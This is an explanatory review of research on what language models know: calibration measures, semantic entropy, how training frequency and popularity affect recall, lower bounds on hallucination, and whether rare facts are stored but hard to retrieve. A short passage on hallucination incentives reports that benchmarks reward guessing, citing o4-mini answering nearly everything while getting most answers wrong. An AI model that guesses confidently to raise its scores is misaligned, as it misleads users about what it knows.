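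Lucky guesses can make unknown facts count as known. For "Which country is X located in?", only 5% of the facts were classed as unknown, against 53% for "Where was X born?" A place name often gives its country away, and there are few enough countries that 160 draws can include the right one by luck. Exact-match marking has the opposite effect because it can reject correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the exact match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were more or less specific than it.

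In the invented example, three answers in ten are right. If all ten prompts would give the same results as that one, Rankin's occupation is weakly known, because the most likely answer, "Judge", is wrong but sampling sometimes produces the right one.

### The commonest answer and the calibration plot

Another measure is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Here the most common answer is "judge", with 60%. For this share to work as a confidence level, the most common answer should be right 60% of the time across all questions where its share is 60%. A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches the share in this way at every level.

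Researchers check this by sorting questions into groups, called bins, by the commonest answer's share, and working out the accuracy in each. These figures are invented:

| Average share of commonest answer | Questions | How often it is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 15% | 10 points |
| 50% | 300 | 35% | 15 points |
| 75% | 200 | 55% | 20 points |
| 95% | 300 | 85% | 10 points |

A calibration plot puts the first column on the horizontal axis and the third on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The average gap, weighted by the number of questions, is the expected calibration error, here 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points.

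Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) drew such a plot for several OpenAI models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and sorted the most common answers into 30 bins by share. Accuracy rose with the share in every model. o1-preview was the best calibrated, with shares that roughly matched its accuracy, and larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

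Two choices affect how well this result applies to other questions. The question writers tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one got it wrong. This removed many facts that those models reliably recall and kept the ones they consistently get wrong, so models of that family should look more overconfident on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching strings, which has the opposite effect of making a model look less sure. In the Rankin example, string matching would lower the share of "judge" from 60% to 40%.

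### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can score an answer without repeating the question. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score lower. To correct for this, researchers often take the geometric mean, which is roughly the probability of a typical token. If "He", "was", "a" and "judge" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65, the product is 0.18 and the geometric mean is 0.65. The one-token answer "Judge" scores 0.36 by either method. The two answers mean the same thing, but the geometric mean gives the longer one nearly twice the score.

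The score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this on five small open models and four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text in front of it. The answers had an average score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking changed as well, with the AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757.

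With that prompt, Kim and Kang also collected each model's stated confidence, the probability that the model writes down for its own answer. Its AUROC was 0.702, so stated confidence did better than word probability in one setting and worse in the other. Any claim that one is better therefore needs to specify the exact prompt.

Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and works on any chatbot, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. All the models Wei and colleagues tested overstated their confidence. A related method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and measures the probability it gives to "True". P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, although it improved with model size.

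### Five scores for the same ten answers

Suppose the model also states that it is 85% confident in "judge".

| Measure | Result for the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from counts | 0.90, where ten different answers would score 2.30 |
| Share of right answers | 30%, weakly known |
| Share of commonest answer | 60%, for "judge" |
| Probability of the words | 0.36 for "Judge", 0.65 for "He was a judge" |
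| Stated confidence | 85% |

The model's stated confidence suggests it is fairly sure, the share of its most common answer suggests it is moderately sure, and the share of correct answers suggests it mostly doesn't know. None of these scores is a mistake, because they measure different things. The 60% is a fair estimate of how often this model will answer "judge", and the 30% is a fair estimate of how often it will be right.

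If Rankin had been a judge, the share of right answers would double to 60%, and the category would change from weakly known to highly known. That category requires only that every zero-temperature answer is right, so the four in ten sampled answers that are wrong don't affect it. The other four scores would stay the same.

### What rewording catches and what resampling catches

Llama 2 7B named a different singer for "Mary Did You Know" in one of Li and colleagues' four wordings. If each wording always draws the same answer, resampling any one of them yields a semantic entropy of 0, and only a comparison between wordings reveals the conflict. The same problem arises when a model has memorized a test question. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models have often trained on the test sets that researchers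 use, and that their performance drops sharply after small changes to the wording. Repeating the original question would give the same answer every time, even though that answer depends on the exact wording.

Rewording can also miss a model's uncertainty when the temperature is zero, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a model gives "judge" a probability of 51% and "politician" 49% in all seven wordings. Every answer is "judge", so the paraphrase score is a perfect 0, but ten draws from any one wording would usually split close to evenly. Resampling also avoids the risk that a bad paraphrase changes the question.

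Sampling several answers to each of several wordings lets a researcher separate variation caused by wording from variation caused by random sampling. The entropy of all the answers pooled together equals the average entropy within each wording plus a remainder due to differences between wordings. If a model always answers "judge" to one wording and "politician" to another, its pooled entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it due to wording. A model that splits evenly between those answers on both wordings has the same pooled entropy, but all of it is due to random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method.

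### How the number of samples and the temperature change the score

OATML advises that about five answers are plenty for semantic entropy, which takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer once the comparisons are included. Five answers may be enough to flag doubtful questions, but small samples make a model look surer than it is. If a model splits evenly between two answers, one will usually come out ahead by chance. The leading answer takes 62% of ten draws on average, and 54% of a hundred. Estimated semantic entropy is also too low in this example, averaging 0.64 over ten draws when the true value is 0.69.

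Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove this bias by splitting the sample, so that the answers used to pick the most common one don't also inflate its score. They draw 50 answers, find the most common among 25 of them, and measure its share of the other 25, then average over ten random splits. But this method's estimate is too low whenever the first half picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. Wang and colleagues show that this error is smaller than the original bias only when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely.

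The number of samples matters even more for the label "unknown", because a single right answer removes it. If a model answers correctly 1% of the time, 160 samples have an 80% chance of including a right answer, while 16 samples have only a 15% chance. A fact can therefore move from unknown to weakly known only because the researcher drew more samples.

Temperature changes the score directly. Earlier, the invented word scores for Rankin were 2, 1 and 0, and those for Edgar Allan Poe were 6, 1 and 0. These are the resulting entropies, with no sampling error:

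| Temperature | Rankin | Poe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.44 |

The model is less certain about Rankin than about Poe at every temperature, so comparisons within one study are safe here. Comparing studies that used different temperatures is unsafe, because the model looks exactly as unsure about Poe at a temperature of 2 as about Rankin at 0.5. Cutting off unlikely words also lowers the entropy, from 0.83 to 0.58 for Rankin at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues used that cutoff and temperature, and found their method fairly insensitive to such details. Kuhn and colleagues got the best predictions of error at a temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers.

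### Comparisons on newer models

The 2023 and 2024 results come from models that are several generations old. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, using trivia and science questions. It separated errors that vary between samples from errors that a model repeats every time. On the varying errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, ahead of P(True) (0.67 to 0.85) and word probability (0.65 to 0.86) in all eight tests. This comparison favours semantic entropy, because the paper selected these errors by disagreement between samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. On the repeated errors, semantic entropy was at best slightly better than guessing, and often worse.

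Researchers may also be relying less on word probabilities because of recent reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that word probabilities may be less reliable for these models. This is probably because the steps have usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the final words get a high probability whichever answer the steps led to.

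Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models from early 2026, so their figures are the most current for the commonest-answer share and for stated confidence. GPT-5.4 sorted the answers by meaning instead of by string. On PopQA, the expected calibration errors were as follows, where lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Commonest answer, all 50 draws | Commonest answer, split sample |
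|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The split-sample share had the lowest error in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set (PopQA, SimpleQA or the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam). Its margin over stated confidence may be somewhat too large, because Wang and colleagues counted every reply with no readable confidence figure as 100% confident. The Claude row is based on 499 questions, while each of the other rows is based on about 2,000.

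Splitting the sample barely changes the PopQA errors, so with 50 draws, most of the gap between how consistently the models answer and how often they are right comes from the models, not from chance. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where its most common answer made up 84% of the draws on average but was right 48% of the time.

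## The view that training frequency sets how well a fact is recalled

If the number of times a fact appears in training determines how well a model recalls it, accuracy should rise with a subject's popularity. Larger models should also recall more facts about obscure subjects, because they can store more.

### Accuracy by page views on PopQA

Mallen and colleagues tested both predictions in *When Not to Trust Language Models* by evaluating ten models, including two versions of GPT-3, on PopQA. The better GPT-3 version, davinci-003, answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo 20B, an open model, answered 25% correctly. Within each question type, the researchers then correlated the logarithm of a subject's monthly page views with whether the model answered correctly. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, which is fairly strong for a right-or-wrong outcome. It was about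 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, probably because that model answered so few questions correctly.

The second prediction held only in part. Larger models did much better on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views, but size barely helped with obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right, GPT-Neo 20B got 16% and davinci-003 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably recall facts about less popular subjects, but that models of practical size would still be unreliable on the most obscure ones.

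They also used the correlation to decide when the model should be given a document, a method they called Adaptive Retrieval. For each question type, they chose a page-view threshold using questions set aside for the purpose. Below the threshold, the system searched Wikipedia and placed the best-matching paragraph before the question, and above it, the model answered without a document.

The popularity rule helps because a retrieved paragraph can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Always giving davinci-003 a retrieved paragraph corrected its answer on 17% of questions but made a right answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions it corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. Choosing perfectly between answering with and without retrieval on each question would have scored 51%. The best version of the rule, which also had the model write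 its own background passage for questions that got no search, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

The rule uses only the question, not the model's confidence. It halved the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA, so popularity predicts what a model knows well enough to save money.

### Splitting subjects into thirds of total popularity

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same gap with other measures of popularity and a wider range of questions. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge, and put them to 16 models. They measured a film's popularity by its votes on IMDb, and that of a general-knowledge subject by the number of facts listed about it in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

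They sorted the subjects by popularity and split the list into three parts, each with a third of the total popularity. For film titles, the "head" has 767 entries, the "torso" 4,113 and the "tail" about 7.5 million. They then drew the same number of questions from each part and told the models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence.

| Model | Answer | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
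| GPT-4 | Right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| | Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| | Unsure | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Right | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| | Wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| | Unsure | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

Both models got less than half as many tail questions right as head questions. GPT-4 didn't answer most tail questions, but of the questions it attempted, it got 63% right in the head, 63% in the torso and 54% in the tail. Llama 2 70B instead attempted about as many questions in every group, and its accuracy on them fell from 35% in the head to 14% in the tail.

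Part of GPT-4's gap may come from hedging rather than missing knowledge. Badhe and colleagues describe how the training that turns a model into an assistant can teach it to hedge on obscure questions, because that training penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer. The Llama 2 result is better evidence for the frequency view because hedging can't explain it.

How steeply accuracy drops depends on how far down the popularity ranking the data goes. GPT-4 answered 59% of film questions correctly in the head, 55% in the torso and 11% in the tail. For books, the figures were 23%, 24% and 17%. The film tail contains millions of titles with almost no votes, whereas the book data covers fewer than 137,000 books, so even its tail books had some readers.

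Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 got only 46% right. This is weaker evidence against the frequency view than it seems, because some questions in *Head-to-Tail* ask for details that few texts give even about famous subjects, such as where a scholar took a doctorate. Sun and colleagues tried to allow for this by also sorting the questions by how common the type of fact was. GPT-4 got 43% right on common types and 37% on less common ones, but ChatGPT did worse on common types, with 19% against 22%.

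### Popularity tiers on newer models

In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran a comparison for *Beyond Questions* on models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 2, which date from 2023. They gave each model a subject and asked for every fact it knew, so they needed no list of questions. Another model checked those statements against Wikipedia and web pages, and checked how many facts from a reference list for that subject the first model had given. They used 200 subjects in each of three tiers, based on how many statements Wikidata has about each subject.

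| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reference facts volunteered | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| | Own statements supported | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reference facts volunteered | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| | Own statements supported | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reference facts volunteered | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
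| | Own statements supported | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 listed many more facts about popular subjects. But the prompt called for 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so it could account for some of the difference. When Giordano and Razniewski changed those ranges in a separate test, the share of reference facts that GPT-5.4 listed varied between about 21% and 27%. That variation of about 6 points is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the 14-point difference between the model's bottom and top popularity tiers.

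The supported share is harder to explain away in this way, and it shows a weaker pattern. It rose by 12 points for DeepSeek V3.2, with almost all of the increase in the top tier, and by less than 4 points for the other two models. The subjects in the bottom tier are also not very obscure, since each needed at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. These results show that the popularity gap persists in a strong 2026 model, but they provide little evidence about the least popular subjects, for which PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* found the lowest accuracy.

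### Exposure, shared weights and interference

Each exposure to a fact shifts the weights slightly, and later training can undo the shift because every fact shares its weights with many others.

A model represents what it is processing as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, which researchers treat as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. If the directions for different facts were all at right angles, the model could read out one fact without interference from the others. But there are far more facts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which is known as superposition. Badhe and colleagues explain that frequent patterns take up the main directions and push rare facts into the noisy directions that remain.

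Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put this into a simple model of recall. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for fact *i*, then looking up that fact gives

*r*ᵢ = ⟨**v**ᵢ, **v**ᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ ⟨**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ⟩, summed over every other fact *j*

The angle brackets denote the overlap between two directions. The first term is the fact's own signal, which grows with its exposure count, and the sum is interference from everything else. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Smith and colleagues treat this overlap as the noise floor and count a fact as recalled if its signal is above that floor.

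As a made-up example, suppose each exposure adds 0.001 to a fact's signal. With 10,000 dimensions the noise floor is 0.01, so a fact needs more than ten exposures to rise above it. With 40,000 dimensions the floor is 0.005, and six exposures are enough. So a larger model recalls rarer facts from the same training text.

Larger models recall more facts, but with diminishing returns, because concept frequencies follow Zipf's law. Smith and colleagues estimated from a database of scholarly concepts that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.23. If a fact's signal is proportional to its exposures and the usable dimensions are proportional to the number of weights, the number of facts with a signal above the noise floor grows as the 0.41 power of model size. A model with ten times as many weights would then recall about 2.5 times as many facts.

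Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the noise floor is a simplification, since real interference also depends on how many other facts are active at once and how strong they are. The model could also explain low memory-strength scores, although they didn't test this. Rewording a question changes which other facts interfere, so a weak signal could be overridden by a different fact each time, while a strong one would be recalled under any wording.

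### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith and colleagues tested the idea on scholarly references, which are easy to check. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy" and "climate change" down to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", and got 8,913 references. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it.

SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each field of each reference with scholarly databases. A matching field scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and an unconfirmed one 0. The reference's score is the weighted average over the fields it includes, with weights of 0.25 each for the title and identifier, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and journal. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.60.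 Another model, Kimi K2, rated each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the reference's quality is the product of the two scores.

As a stand-in for frequency in the training text, Smith and colleagues counted the works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. It lists 1,222,665 works for climate change and 32 for the rural dropout topic. They then fitted this formula:

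quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

*P* is the model's size in billions of weights, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit includes only 16 of the models, all of them "dense", meaning they use all their weights for every word. With 24 topics per model, there are 384 data points.

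For a model with 70 billion weights and the topic of climate change, log₁₀ *P* is 1.845 and log₁₀ *S* is 6.087. The sum inside the brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, so the predicted quality is σ(0.34) = 0.58. For the rural dropout topic, log₁₀ *S* is 1.505, so the sum is −1.77 and the predicted quality is 0.15. The table shows the same calculation for two other model sizes, along with the number of works a topic would need for a predicted quality of 0.5.

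| Model size | Climate change | Rural dropout prevention | Works needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

In the formula, a model needs only about half as many weights to reach the same quality on a topic with ten times as many works. Among these models, size explains 42.1% of the variance in quality, and topic frequency explains a further 17.8%. These shares depend on the models and topics included. Model sizes range from 1 to 405 billion weights, which changes the sum inside the brackets by 3.9, while differences in topic frequency change it by 2.5. In a study of similar-sized models, frequency would explain a larger share.

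The other 40% includes large differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 over all topics and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05, presumably because their training data and methods differed.

Two further results fit the interference account. Among real references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion version, so the larger model recalled less-cited papers. The smallest models relied on very common material. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

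The formula also made reasonably good predictions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that was not used to fit it. This model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only a small part of them at a time. The formula predicted a quality score of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural dropout prevention, and the model scored 0.90 and 0.43. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The rounded coefficients they published give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

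But comparing only those two topics is misleading. Across all 24, the rank correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality and topic size was 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since the model averaged 0.85 and had little room to improve. A ceiling compresses the scores without changing their order, though, so something else must also have affected the order more than frequency did. Chance is one candidate, since there were only ten references per topic.

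#### Other reasons for low scores on small topics

Naming ten relevant papers is harder for a small topic. For climate change, a model can pick the ten it recalls best out of more than a million, but for rural dropout prevention it has to find ten where the catalogue lists only 32. A model could therefore remember the average paper on both topics equally well and still do better on climate change. Smith and colleagues note that their count does not separate the number of facts in a topic from how often each appears, and that models may list the references they are most likely to get right first.

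The relevance score may add to the gap. Almost any climate paper is relevant to climate change, but a real paper on school dropout in general is only partly relevant to preventing dropout in rural areas and would lose half its marks.

Another concern is that Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, which graded all the references. The paper declares this, and the other four authors checked the tool against human judgements without using his ratings. The tool agreed with the human raters on 94% of 301 ratings and never accepted a fabricated reference. All 17 disagreements were over references to real papers that it failed to confirm, each with at least one wrong detail. The check makes it unlikely that the tool favoured the models, deliberately or accidentally. It may still miss more real papers on niche topics, where databases are less complete, which would exaggerate the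 effect of frequency. But it missed 11% of the real papers in the check, too few to produce a gap as large as the one between 0.90 and 0.43.

### Facts seen once and the floor on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a link between frequency and error mathematically, not from test scores. It extends an earlier proof from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). It concludes that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant.

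The proof starts with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid, given an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can do this by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging them. If a person never appeared in training, every birthday looks equally plausible to the model, so it can only guess whether a given date is right. Its judgments will be wrong about half the time, so a date it writes for that person will nearly always be wrong.

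The next step is to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to do this by counting the things seen exactly once. Suppose a text has ten birthday statements: six about Albert Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two little-known chemists. The two chemists account for two of the ten statements, so roughly 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people the text has not mentioned.

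The number of once-seen facts therefore indicates how many facts are missing, but the model doesn't necessarily get the once-seen facts themselves wrong. A model could memorise both chemists' birthdays from a single mention and the floor would still apply, because of all the people it never read about. So the proof supports the frequency view only for the difference between no exposure and some. It doesn't show that a model recalls a fact better after ten exposures than after two, as the popularity results seem to suggest.

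The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*sr* is the share of training statements that are one-off mentions, |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training statements and *δ* measures miscalibration. With *sr* at 20% and no miscalibration, the lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million. The 20% in the headline example is the limit for a very large training set.

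A model can get below the floor if it is miscalibrated. The usual training objective keeps *δ* small for base models, but later training can raise it by teaching the model to say "I don't know". GPT-4 similarly answered "unsure" to 65% of the *Head-to-Tail* tail questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers have a reason to limit this training, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly everything, though it gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong.

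The proof also assumes that facts are arbitrary, with nothing to make one candidate answer more likely than another. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can often guess the nationality of someone it never read about. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the bound in the 2023 version of the proof gives no information once the training set passes a certain size, and that removing this limit requires an additional assumption about the probabilities of facts. The basic prediction has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and found that errors rose with it.

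### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

None of the popularity studies above counted how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. They used proxies such as page views, which are noisy. Noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect of exposure could be stronger than measured. But some of the error is systematic. Mallen and colleagues point out that page views depend on when they are counted, and a politician forgotten since the 1950s may appear in many old newspapers in the training data.

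The evidence is also correlational, and popular subjects have other advantages. People write about them in more ways, test questions about them are more likely to have leaked into training text, and their names tend to be easier for a model to process. Badhe and colleagues explain that tokenizers often keep a common word whole but split a rare name into several pieces, which makes the name harder to learn. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Smith and colleagues note that newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data, so their study can't separate the effects of size and data, and that only controlled training runs could show that frequency is the cause. Other researchers have since counted how often facts appear in open training text or controlled the number themselves.

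Every study here scores the model's answers, so even a perfect count of how often a fact appears in the training data would not show why the model gets it wrong. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it for that question.

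## The view that rare facts are stored but hard to retrieve

A model that can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may still have the answer, Oasis, stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the largest models now store nearly all the facts they were tested on, including the rare ones, and that popularity mainly affects whether a model can retrieve a stored fact. They agree that frequency matters, but dispute the usual reading of the long-tail results, which is that models lack the capacity to hold rare facts. Missing facts would require more training text or larger models, but if the facts are stored and hard to reach, developers could get more right answers from the models they already have.

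### Ten questions about one fact

The evidence comes from WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts taken from Wikipedia. One of them is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The Wikipedia page mentions the band before it mentions Paterson. A question that asks for Paterson therefore follows the order of the text and is a "direct" question, while one that asks for the band is a "reverse" question. Each fact has ten tasks:

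| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The opening of the page, up to "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The same opening, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, two wordings | Only a question asking who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, two wordings | Only a question asking which band he formed | Love and Money |
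| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | One of the options |

The model does each task eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. The grade for a task is

*g* = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Partly right answers and refusals count as neither right nor wrong. A model passes a task if *g* is above 0.5, so three right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals is a pass (0.75), while four right and four wrong is a fail (0.5).

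A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a lower standard for encoding, because reproducing the fact once in its original context shows that the weights store it, and because a chat model can fail the completion task by continuing the sentence in another sensible way. In their view, a model that knows a fact can give it however the question is worded and in either direction.

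The study tested 13 models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. The passage tasks always ran without thinking, to give models less chance to work out an answer they had not stored.

### Popular and rare facts

The table shows seven of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and the number after each name is its size in billions of weights.

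| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Small models still don't store many of the facts. Gemma 3 1B failed to reproduce 85% of them even when given the page, and by this measure most of the facts it got wrong were missing from its weights. Storage improves quickly with model size, and most of the remaining errors in the leading models involve facts that they encoded but couldn't recall.

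Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts the model knew without thinking: 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. This 24-point gap would shrink by about 3 points if the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and by about 20 if it had recalled them as often. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, and the exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models.

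### One loose test and one strict one

Some of the difference between "encoded" and "known" follows from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, with or without a passage, and that the results are independent. It would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, although it recalls facts equally well in both settings. This example overstates the effect because real results are not independent, since an easy fact tends to be easy in every task. Still, the gap between 98% and 72% is little evidence by itself that facts are stored but hard to retrieve.

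*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog commentary on the study, makes a similar point and then defends the popularity result. It argues that a gap caused only by mismatched tests would rise and fall together for popular and obscure facts, but in the data the gap is far wider for obscure ones.

That defence doesn't work, because a difference in strength alone can produce this pattern when one test is easier than the other. Suppose each fact has one strength, strengths follow a bell curve, and popular facts are stronger by 0.87 standard deviations on average. Suppose also that a fact passes the passage tasks if its strength is above a low threshold, and the four questions if it is above a higher one. With suitable thresholds, 99.4% of popular facts and 95.1% of rare ones pass the passage tasks, while 85.5% and 57.5% pass the four questions. The measured figures for Gemini 3 Pro are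 99.5%, 94.5%, 84% and 60%. Each tier has only about 430 facts, so the small differences between the predicted and measured figures could be due to chance. The passage tasks hide most of the difference in strength because nearly all facts are above the low threshold.

The popularity result is equally consistent with rare facts being fully stored but hard to retrieve and with rare facts being weakly stored, in which case a page of related names helps the model recall them. In the interference account put forward by Smith and colleagues, the weakly stored facts would be those whose signal is close to the noise floor. Which description is right matters less than whether anything besides more exposure can help the model recall such facts. Thinking and certain kinds of training are both relevant to that question.

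### Guesses from the passage, and the choice of facts

A model could also pass the passage tasks by guessing. The passages average 116 words, and a model with broad knowledge might guess from one about US 1, the highway along the American east coast, that the older road it mostly replaced was called the "Atlantic Highway". Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose only facts that the preceding text doesn't give away, and Gemma 3 1B's score of 14% suggests that a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage. Strong models are better at guessing, but testing them on passages about events after their training ended would show how much better, since any correct answer would have to be a guess.

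The choice of facts is a bigger limit. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably stored, so that even small models would sometimes pass. They took every fact from the opening paragraphs of a Wikipedia page. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text, and other websites copy those openings, so even a page with few readers may have given a model many exposures. The pipeline then dropped any fact for which a web search found several possible answers. The test therefore excludes details that appeared only once, in a local newspaper for example.

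The "rare" facts in WikiProfile are therefore the less popular part of a fairly prominent collection, and the best models have encoded 95–98% of this collection. Calderon and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to other sources. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise. It estimates how many weights a closed model has by asking it 1,400 questions about details that a model can't work out, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. The method works only if larger models store more of these facts, so it would fail if the leading models had already stored almost all of them.

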